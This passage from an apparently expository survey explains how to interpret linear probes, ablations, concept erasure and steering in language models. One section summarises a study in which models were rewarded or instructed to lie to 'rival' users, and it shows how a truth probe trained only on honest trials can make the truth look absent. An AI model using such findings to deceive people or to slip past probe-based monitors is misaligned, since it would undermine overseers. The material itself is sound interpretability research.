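This differs from comparing a probe on h with a separate probe on B. An activation might record the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on it would do worse than a probe on word identity, because most words are not ambiguous, but the activation would contain exactly the information that word identity lacks. In ELMo, the first layer's advantage over fixed word vectors was 0.20 bits in a direct comparison, and the second layer's was 0.16. The conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from information that the word vectors already supplied.

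For a truth probe, B could contain the statement's words, its length, whether it has a negation, and the probability the model assigns to its wording. A positive gain would then mean that the activation contains information about truth that a linear probe can't get from those features. B has to be limited in some way because h depends only on the text. If B contained the full text and the probe could compute any function of it, the gain would always be zero.

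The output Y can also serve as the baseline. If a probe detects only the model's upcoming answer, adding h to Y should not improve the prediction of V. Y should be the gap between the scores of "True" and "False", not just the chosen word, because otherwise a probe that detects the model's confidence could appear to add information about truth.

However, a zero gain over Y does not show that the model ignores V. If a model works out whether each statement is true and always answers accordingly, V determines the answer, but the gain is zero because Y already contains all the information about V.

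Conditioning on Y can also create a correlation between independent variables. Suppose that half of all statements are true and, independently, half are familiar, and that a model answers "True" whenever a statement is true, familiar, or both. An activation that records only familiarity has no information about truth on its own. But among statements that the model calls "True", every unfamiliar one is true, while only half of the familiar ones are. Knowing Y leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty about truth, and knowing both Y and familiarity leaves 0.50. Conditional on Y, the activation therefore provides 0.19 bits of information about truth, even though it encodes only familiarity.

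### Variables that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether models encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training set was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained the same models on an equally large sample with mixed tenses and probed both versions for tense.

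A probe for tense was 82.8 percent accurate on one model when tense had been constant in the model's training data and 82.9 percent accurate when it had varied. Guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information about tense came from word vectors that other researchers had trained earlier on general text. In a separate comparison, starting from random word vectors reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, but accuracy was still about the same for models trained on constant and mixed tenses.

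Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial version of the task in which the correct answer depended only on the first letters of two strings, and they inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller models.

These experiments used older kinds of networks and probes with a hidden layer of 200 units, so the exact numbers may not hold for linear probes on transformers. They show that a property can be decodable even when using it wouldn't help the model with its task, but they don't quite show that the property has no effect on the model's outputs. A model trained only on the past tense might still give different answers if someone changed its encoding of tense, since nothing in training prevented this.

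### Probes that mix in other variables

A probe can also rely on the wrong features even when the features of V alone allow perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

For example, suppose the first entry of an activation depends on V and the second depends on a correlated variable. The training set has two examples with V = 1, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two with V = 0, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of the first entry classifies all four correctly. But when a line can separate the classes perfectly, standard training tends towards the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest example. A probe that uses only the first entry has a margin of 1, while one that weights both entries equally has a margin of about 1.41, so training tends towards using both entries.

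The trained probe therefore gives the correlated variable as much weight as V, and its perfect accuracy does not reveal this. The general condition Kumar and colleagues give for this problem is that the correlated features correctly separate the examples nearest to the dividing line. Their result also matters for experiments that delete a probe's direction, because the deletion can remove the correlated variable too.

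### Perfect aliasing

The problem is worst when two variables agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. The prompt changes which letter stands for which bit on every trial, so a probe for the bit cannot succeed by detecting the letter.

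On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe for truth on these trials is identical to training one for the prescribed answer. On rival trials the two variables are always opposite, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals until it lied on every rival trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked nearly every pair of trials backwards. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth. But a probe trained on both kinds of trials had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. Other models gave the following results at the final layer:

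| Model | How it came to deceive | Rival trials answered falsely | AUC, trained on ally trials | AUC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, but it gave all rivals the same answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, but it gave all rivals the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

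The last two rows clearly show that a probe can decode a variable that doesn't affect the output. These models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet a probe could read the bit perfectly from the activation that produced the answer.

The comparison between the two kinds of probe is not entirely fair. The probe trained on both kinds of trials had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled examples of deception, which a researcher monitoring a real system may not have. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for the inferred bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The later rise is evidence against simple copying, but models in this version deceived much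 less reliably.

Even a test on held-out ally trials can't resolve the ambiguity. Under one set of instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUC for truth of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Jayabahu also tried steering along the direction of the probe trained on both kinds of trials. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, this produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000, even with a push 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. The size of the push may partly explain this null result. In Qwen2.5-14B, a push 2.18 times the typical length made the model tell rivals the truth on 56.9 percent of trials where the bit was 1. This result is also hard to interpret, because a push towards the answer "1" would have the same effect on those trials as a push towards truth.

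In a Gemma model that deceived because of its instructions, pushing along the direction from the ally-trained probe affected the output much more than pushing along the direction from the more accurate truth probe. When the bit was 1, different pushes along the first direction produced between 16.1 and 92.9 percent truthful answers, while pushes along the second produced only between 36.5 and 52.4 percent.

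### The argument from linear access

The evidence so far mostly counts against probes. The best argument for them is that transformers also use linear operations to extract information from activations. Attention applies a linear map to the activations it copies between positions, feed-forward steps begin with weighted sums, and the final conversion from activation to token scores is linear. If a weighted sum can extract V, later layers could do the same in a single step.

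Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) present a theorem along these lines in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Let W be one of the model's linear maps, such as the final conversion to token scores, and let h be the activation it takes as input. If some weighted sum of W's outputs equals V on every input, then some weighted sum of the activation, w·h, does too. Two inputs with the same V must therefore have the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the part of the activation relevant to V lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts.

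The theorem assumes that V is linearly decodable, so it can't explain why V should be. It also requires only that a suitable weighted sum exists, not that the model uses it. This requirement is very weak for the final conversion, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so in general any weighted sum of the entries can be rewritten as a weighted sum of token scores. Any variable that a perfect linear probe can read then satisfies the assumption, including variables that don't affect whether the model prefers "True" or "False".

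Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do modular division, with a small neural network in place of the linear output map. In some runs this output network was about 95 percent accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was about 20 percent accurate. In other runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. This suggests that a model can keep information in a nonlinear form when the part that reads it is nonlinear, and that a linear reader makes a linear form more likely.

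They also built classifiers from directions found without labelled examples. For instance, they used the activation for the word "France" as the direction for recognizing descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama 3 8B, these classifiers picked the right country out of five 83 percent of the time and the right emotion out of six 52 percent of the time. They cannot have learned the labels, but these figures come from the best of many attention heads, which partly reintroduces the problem of choosing by score.

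All this supports the claim that if later layers read V linearly, V will be linearly decodable. We need the converse, that if V is linearly decodable, later layers probably read it. How strongly the first claim supports the second depends on how often unused variables are also decodable. Suppose a variable has a 20 percent chance of being used before probing, and 90 percent of used variables are linearly decodable. A successful probe raises the chance of use to 43 percent if 30 percent of unused variables are decodable, but only to 22 percent if 80 percent are. Ravichander and colleagues' results suggest that unused variables can be decodable quite often, so a linear probe's success is evidence of use, but it may be weak.

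The argument also may not cover cases where a model multiplies two linear readings together, as an attention step does to decide which earlier positions to draw on, a limit that Saurez and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the probe is wrong

An observer learns the most from inputs on which the probe's reading of V is wrong, because the model's output can then match the reading or the true value, but not both. On most inputs all three agree, so the observer can't tell whether the output follows the reading or the true value.

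Suppose a model adds a list of numbers, and a probe reads the running total partway through. On one list the true total is 47, but the probe reads 41. If the model's final answer is also too low by 6, and this keeps happening on other lists, the probe's errors are not just noise in the probe. They reflect something in the activation that is connected to the output. If the final answers are usually right, the output probably doesn't depend on whatever the probe reads. (A badly fitted probe could also misread an encoding that the model reads correctly, so confident errors are the most useful ones.)

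The test is more convincing for quantities than for yes-or-no variables, because two separate processes are unlikely to make the same numerical error by chance. A truth probe can be wrong about a statement in only one way, and difficulty alone can make its errors coincide with the model's. For example, 100 of 1,000 statements might be hard, and the probe and the model might each get half of those wrong, independently, and all the easy ones right. Each would then be wrong on 5 percent of all statements, but the model would be wrong on half of the statements the probe gets wrong. The model's output would appear to follow the probe's reading even though only difficulty connects them. A researcher should therefore compare statements of similar difficulty.

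Jayabahu describes a version of this test for the secret-bit game but does not report its result. When the model fails to give the prescribed answer, a researcher could check whether the ally-trained probe agrees with the prescribed answer or with the model's actual answer.

If the output follows the probe's mistakes, we can rule out that the model computes its answer from a separate, accurate encoding of V. We still can't rule out a shared cause. If an early layer encodes a 7 as a 1, the running total will be too low by 6, and so will an answer that the model computes from the same wrong digit by another route. The probe might also be detecting a wrong answer that the model has already computed. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to change the running total inside the model while leaving the wrongly encoded digit unchanged.

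## Experiments that delete the decoded variable

If a model uses its encoding of V, removing the encoding should change what the model does. Removing part of an activation is called ablation. Researchers usually conclude that the model needed V if it gets worse at its task after the ablation, and that it did not need V if nothing changes. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed V and that it removed nothing else, and neither assumption is easy to satisfy.

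### Deleting one direction

The simplest ablation starts from the probe's weights, rescaled to give a vector w of length 1. It subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h' = h − (h·w)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·w = 2, and h' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The product h'·w is 0 for this and every other input, so the original probe gives the same answer whatever the statement. The researcher replaces h with h' during the forward pass and lets the remaining layers run.

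Deleting h1 distinguishes the two small networks described earlier, which probing could not do. Setting h1 to 0 never changes the output of network B, which does not use h1. In network A, it changes the output on the half of inputs where h1 was 1.

However, setting the component along w to 0 can give later layers an extreme value, for example when the component normally lies between 9 and 11. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that later parts of a network may rely on a component's usual value as a constant, so they consider it sounder to substitute an average.

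### The refit test

V can remain in the activation after one probe has been disabled. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked for this by training a new probe on the ablated activations. The networks had to track a variable as they read a sequence, such as the depth of nested brackets or the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). In a small Mamba network, which updates a running state instead of using attention, the original parity probe was 98.7 percent accurate, and a new probe trained after the deletion was 98.8 percent accurate. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.

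Jiang explains this with a network that stores a binary variable y twice, so that h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses only the first entry. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry. The model's performance collapses if the later layers read the first entry, but doesn't change if they read the second. The activation still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do its task without y.

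A collapse would still show that the output depends on the first entry. If the entry encodes only y, that is evidence that the model uses this encoding of y. Finding no effect would show only that the model does not rely on that copy.

A single deletion can also fail because of how the probe was fitted. Researchers often rescale each entry of the activation before fitting a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale can produce a direction along which activations barely vary. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, activations varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one. Deleting the parity direction reduced accuracy by 0.02 percent, which doesn't show whether the model uses parity.

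### Deleting until no probe succeeds

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. This usually takes several rounds because many directions can each carry part of the information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this procedure into a test of what a model uses. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

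| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after removing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
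| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases much better than chance, but removing this information from BERT's representations slightly improved its predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

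With only six properties, though, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation. The properties also rank in the same order by how much their deletion harmed BERT's predictions as by the number of directions removed. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and the random control for grammatical relations did almost as much damage as the real deletion. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to say which property matters most.

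The kinds of errors are better evidence than their number. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT and removed information about its part of speech (one of 12 categories), BERT began to replace grammatical words with words of the wrong type, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a". Across about 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. Harding's use criterion requires this sort of change, because losing part-of-speech information should cause confusion between parts of speech.

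Jiang used repeated deletion on two pretrained models, after training them further to track parity. Deleting one direction had little reliable effect on either. The study then deleted up to 256 of each activation's 768 dimensions and calculated the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The loss was 0.71 for Pythia-160M, a small transformer, and 0.89 for the 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Deleting random subspaces of the same size produced losses of 0.024 and 0.013, respectively. Representations that seemed irrelevant when Jiang deleted one direction accounted for most of the models' performance on the task.

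These figures varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation across four runs of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete, since new probes still averaged 54 percent accuracy on Pythia and 64 percent on Mamba, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Deleting random directions can also do harm. When the task was to track bracket depth, removing 256 random directions lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

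### Smaller cuts

Repeated deletion removes more than it needs to. Suppose V is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the activation is (V + n, n), where n is small unrelated noise. This is the earlier case in which the best probe subtracts the second entry from the first. Different deletions leave different things behind:

| What the researcher deletes | What remains of (V + n, n) |
|---|---|
| The probe's direction | (V/2 + n, V/2 + n) |
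| Two directions, by iterative nullspace projection | (0, 0) |
| The direction between the two class averages | (0, n) |
| The part that LEACE removes | (n, n) |

Deleting the probe's direction spreads V over both entries, so a new probe can still decode V. Deleting the new probe's direction as well removes V but also destroys n, so a model that used only n would stop working even though it never used V.

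The deletion in the third row works because the average activation is (1, 0) when V is 1 and (−1, 0) when V is −1, so the averages differ only in the first entry. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed deleting this difference directly. In an experiment on gender in word vectors, one such deletion blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection and disturbed the other relationships between words less.

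*LEACE* (2023) introduced the method in the last row, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a yes-or-no variable, we can write it as

h' = h − (w·(h − m))d

Here m is the average activation, d is the difference between the class averages, and w contains the weights of the best least-squares probe, scaled so that w·d = 1. Ordinary ablation uses the same direction to measure V and to subtract it. LEACE measures V with the probe's weights but subtracts it along the line between the class averages. Of all deletions of this form that block linear probes, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

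The method rests on a theorem that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average activation, so if the class averages are equal, the probe's average output is the same for every class. The theorem covers convex measures of error, including the one that logistic probes minimize.

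*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUC is not such a measure. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for false statements, and for true statements it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, but the AUC is 0.75. A researcher who tests an erasure with AUC may therefore still find information about V.

The choice of deletion method can change which layer appears to matter most. *LEACE* repeated the experiment on parts of speech in BERT, deleting the information from one layer at a time. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had their largest effect at layer 6, yet parts of speech were still partly decodable. The LEACE result is more credible evidence of where BERT relies on parts of speech, because nullspace projection removed nearly half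 of the activation's dimensions.

### When deletion changes nothing

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on a task with known variables that determine the correct answer. The model has to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single phrase. For example, "Some dogs bark" implies "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not imply "No animals bark". The two variables are how the differing phrases are related and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

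One of the five models that Rozanova and colleagues tested, a version of BERT's successor RoBERTa, was 79.8 percent accurate. Removing both variables from its last layer raised accuracy by 0.3 points. When they removed the correct answer itself, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, although the accuracy of a probe for the answer fell from 78 to 41 percent. Only one of the five models lost more than two points when they removed the answer, with a drop of 16.5 points.

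The model can't answer correctly without some information about the answer, so the deletion must have failed if it did no damage. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the activations contain redundant information and that the procedure deleted too few of the activations' many dimensions. But they also describe the model's final step as linear, and a linear step that still gets 78 percent of answers right is a successful linear classifier. So either their probes missed information that a linear classifier could use, or the final step was not purely linear.

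They then tried the opposite operation, which they call mnestic probing: keeping only the directions that the probes identified and deleting the rest. The model's accuracy rose sharply as they restored the directions for the correct answer or for the two variables combined, and almost as fast with the directions for the relation between the phrases. The directions for the surrounding sentence helped little more than other directions did.

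Amnesic probing removes a subspace to test whether the model needs it. Mnestic probing keeps only that subspace to test whether it is sufficient, and this test works even when the same information is also stored elsewhere in the model. A sufficient subspace may still contain correlated variables. Comparison with random subspaces also needs care, because some sets of only three random directions restored the model's full accuracy while others left it far lower.

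When a model stores redundant copies of a variable, deleting one copy can leave the output unchanged even if the deletion is perfect and the model uses the variable. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two copies of V is 1, and 0 otherwise. Setting one copy to 0 never changes the output, but setting both to 0 changes it whenever V is 1. A researcher who deletes only one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

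V can also survive in a nonlinear form. If h1 and h2 are independent fair coin flips and V = h1 XOR h2, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) whether V is 0 or 1. LEACE would remove nothing, and a later layer could still compute V. Something similar may have happened in one of Jiang's small Mamba networks. Deleting 23 directions from the last of its four layers reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, but the network did the task as well as before. No later layer existed that could have recomputed the parity.

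*LEACE* conjectures that there is no practical way to make a variable unrecoverable by any nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain V in encrypted form.

In most experiments, later layers have a chance to recover what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Davies and Khakzar suggest that such recoveries are evidence that BERT had also encoded the property nonlinearly. But later layers might instead compute a word's part of speech from the neighboring words, which would not require a nonlinear encoding.

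One response is to erase V at every layer. *LEACE* does this from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier erasures have already changed. Erasing part-of-speech information this way greatly increased language models' prediction error. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69.

### When deletion does damage

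Worse predictions after a deletion are evidence that the model needed V only if the deletion removed V and not something else. In the same experiment on every layer, LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's error to 1.73 bits. An alternative method, which also blocks linear probes but changes the activations more, raised it to 3.24 bits. Both methods removed the parts of speech, so the difference must come from other damage. *LEACE* notes that a researcher who used only the alternative would have overestimated the importance of parts of speech.

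Even the smaller intervention may disrupt computations that have nothing to do with parts of speech. LEACE raised the error of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits achievable by ignoring context and predicting each token from its frequency. Losing part-of-speech information should make the model less informed, but it is hard to see why it would make its predictions worse than ones that ignore context.

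A more specific danger is that the deletion can also change a variable correlated with V. In the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues' work, the probe weights V (the first entry) and a correlated variable (the second) equally. Deleting the probe's direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) and (3, −1) into (2, −2), which changes both entries. A model that reads only the second entry could then change its answers even though it never used V.

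Comparing the results with deletions of random directions does not solve this problem. A probe's direction may line up with several variables the model relies on, while a random direction rarely lines up with any. If deleting the probe's direction does more damage, then that direction matters, but it is still unclear which variable is responsible. Davies and Khakzar raise the same concern about separate deletions. If removing A and removing B have the same effect on the output, the experiment does not show which one explains it.

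To test whether the deletion had removed only the intended property, Elazar and colleagues attached the property's correct value to each activation after the deletion and retrained the step that predicts words. If nothing else had been removed, accuracy should recover. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 percent, above its original level. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8 percent, which suggests that the deletion had removed other useful information. The control is imperfect because retraining changes the model. Without any deletion, the same extra labels and training raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so part of the recovery may have come from the retraining.

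### Measuring completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well interventions meet the two requirements. A deletion is complete if it fully removes V, and selective if it leaves other variables unchanged. For this, they trained separate "validation probes" on data that they had not used to design the intervention.

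For a yes-or-no variable, let p be the probability that the validation probe gives to one of the two answers after the deletion. Then

completeness = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

Completeness equals 1 when the probe is evenly split between the variable's values and 0 when it is certain of one. If the probe gives one of two values a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.2. Selectivity measures how little the deletion changes a validation probe's probabilities for another variable. It is 1 minus the ratio of that change to the largest possible change. Canby and colleagues combine completeness (C) and selectivity (S) into a reliability score with their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low.

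They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the missing verb should be "locks" and not "lock". The target variable was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the variable to preserve was the number of the nearby noun, "keys". At the last layer, the best settings gave these scores:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
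|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Deletes the subject's number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes it with as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes singular to plural, or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as nullspace projection but pushes the activation to the other side of their dividing lines. It was far more complete than nullspace projection, and in most settings it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three layers. In the first nine, nonlinear methods for changing the grammatical number scored higher. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, have since applied the same measures to edits of this kind in Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. They choose each edit to raise the score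 of the desired word, so a change in the output is built into the method and cannot by itself show that the model uses V.

The low completeness of deletion does not necessarily mean that the activations still contain V. A validation probe could give "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every altered activation, whatever the original subject. Its output would then carry no information about the subject's number, but completeness would still be only 0.2. The refit test avoids this problem by training a new probe on the altered activations.

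Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of deletion itself. In an English sentence, a subject like "boy" is always singular or plural, so no natural activation represents a subject without number, and the validation probes never trained on one. Changing the subject from singular to plural does have a natural counterpart, the sentence about "the boys", and it predicts a definite change in the output, from "locks" to "lock".

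## Experiments that push activations along the probe's direction

Switching a subject from singular to plural is one form of a more general experiment, in which a researcher pushes the activation from one value of V towards another and checks whether the output changes to match. With a truth probe, the researcher could run the model on "The city of Paris is in Germany", push the activation towards that of a true statement, and see whether the answer moves from "False" towards "True".

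### Steering and its controls

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation and lets the remaining layers run:

h' = h + αd

Here d has length 1 and α sets the strength of the push, with negative values reversing its direction. The simplest choice for d is the probe's weight vector w, also rescaled to length 1. Then w·h' = w·h + α, so a large enough α of the right sign always changes the probe's prediction. Because the arithmetic guarantees this change, the experiment's only finding is how the push affects the model's output.

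Almost any push will change the output if it is large enough, so researchers compare the effect with that of random directions at the same strength. As with deletions, a random direction is an easy baseline to beat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) make a stricter comparison. They measure how far each push shifts the model's next-token probabilities after unrelated sentences, then compare directions at strengths that cause the same small shift. A direction then can't appear more effective simply because it disturbs the model more, at least on unrelated text.

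Researchers also try a range of strengths, since results from a single value of α can be misleading. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, pushed four language models towards topics such as yoga and coffee. A moderate push along a yoga probe's direction made Gemma 2 2B mention a yoga studio. A stronger push made it repeat "the one and only" without mentioning yoga. Someone who tried only the stronger push would have concluded that the direction had nothing to do with yoga.

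The same example shows why the output has to stay coherent. Bhalla and colleagues had a language model rate each text for grammar, consistency and relevance, and its ratings agreed well with human readers' ratings. For true-or-false questions, researchers can count how often the model still outputs "True" or "False", but this is a weak check because a badly disrupted model may still do so.

### The direction for reading V and the direction for changing it

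A direction that is ideal for reading V can be poor for changing it. In the earlier example, V is −1 or 1 and the activation is (V + n, n), where n is independent noise. The probe (1, −1) reads V exactly, but the difference between the class averages is (2, 0).

Now suppose a researcher wants to change V from −1 to 1, starting from the activation (−1 + n, n). Adding (1, −1) and adding (2, 0) both move the probe's reading from −1 to 1. But adding (2, 0) gives (1 + n, n), which is exactly the activation the model would have had if V had been 1. Adding (1, −1) gives (n, n − 1), which is the activation for V = 1 with the noise lowered by 1. The effect on the output depends on what the later layers read:

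| What a later layer reads | Does it use V? | Change after adding (1, −1) | Change after adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2, which equals V | Yes | +2 | +2 |
| h1, which equals V + n | Yes | +1 | +2 |
| h1 + h2, which equals V + 2n | Yes | 0 | +2 |
| h2, which equals n | No | −1 | 0 |

Steering along the probe's direction has no effect in the third row, even though the layer uses V, and has an effect in the last row, even though the layer doesn't. Steering along the difference between the averages gives the right result in every row.

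*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2013) gives the general result for brain recordings. It distinguishes between a filter, which is the set of weights that extract a signal from the data, and an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single linear probe, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one entry of the activation and the probe's output. In the example, the probe's output is V, which covaries with the first entry and not with the second, so the pattern lies along (1, 0), the same line as the difference between the averages. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

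The difference between the averages includes everything that varies with V in the data, so if most true statements in the sample are familiar, steering along it will change familiarity too. This direction worked perfectly in the example only because n was independent of V.

Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering in three language models, with truthfulness and sentiment as the variables. They tested a series of directions, ranging from one close to the best linear classifier to the difference between the two classes' average activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and variable, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between the averages than those that worked best for probing. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the difference between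 the averages, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering test used matching texts.

The mismatch may have causes other than correlated noise. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas call it the "predict/control discrepancy" and suggest that a model may have several features related to one topic, such as toxicity. A probe fitted at one token may then rely on a different combination of these features from the one that controls the output. A wide gap between the averages also does not guarantee that steering will work. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a correlation of only −0.045 between the size of the gap and the strength of the steered behavior.

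### Othello-GPT

The leading success for this kind of experiment is with Othello-GPT, the board-game model mentioned earlier. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs are trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of many squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time.

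"Emergent World Representations" used a probe with a hidden layer because its linear probes for black, white and empty Othello squares were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Each edit to the encoded board adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's prediction for one chosen square changed to a different color. The edit was repeated after each subsequent layer, up to the last, because in some games the next layer restored the original color, presumably using information from earlier positions that the edit had not touched.

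If the model uses the encoded board, its predictions after the edit should match the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues took the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on that board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missed. The edit reduced these errors from 2.68 to 0.12 per case, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

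*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the encoding is linear when each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on these labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 75 percent for black, white and empty. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. No linear probe can read this XOR structure, so the earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen a slightly wrong variable.

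Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board by plain steering, adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square at every layer:

| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's color | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are stronger evidence than a typical steering success because the same push has different effects in different games, each correct for its board. Changing the color of one disc may make a move in one corner legal on one board and a move in the opposite corner legal on another. A direction that only raised the score of a particular move could not produce both effects, so the later layers must be combining the edited square with the rest of the board, roughly as the rules require.

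Even so, the edits do not show that the model always chooses its moves this way. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. The model may have a shortcut for these positions, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Steering the encoded board still worked there, with only 0.11 errors per case, so the board can affect the model's endgame moves even if the model does not ordinarily need all of it to find them.

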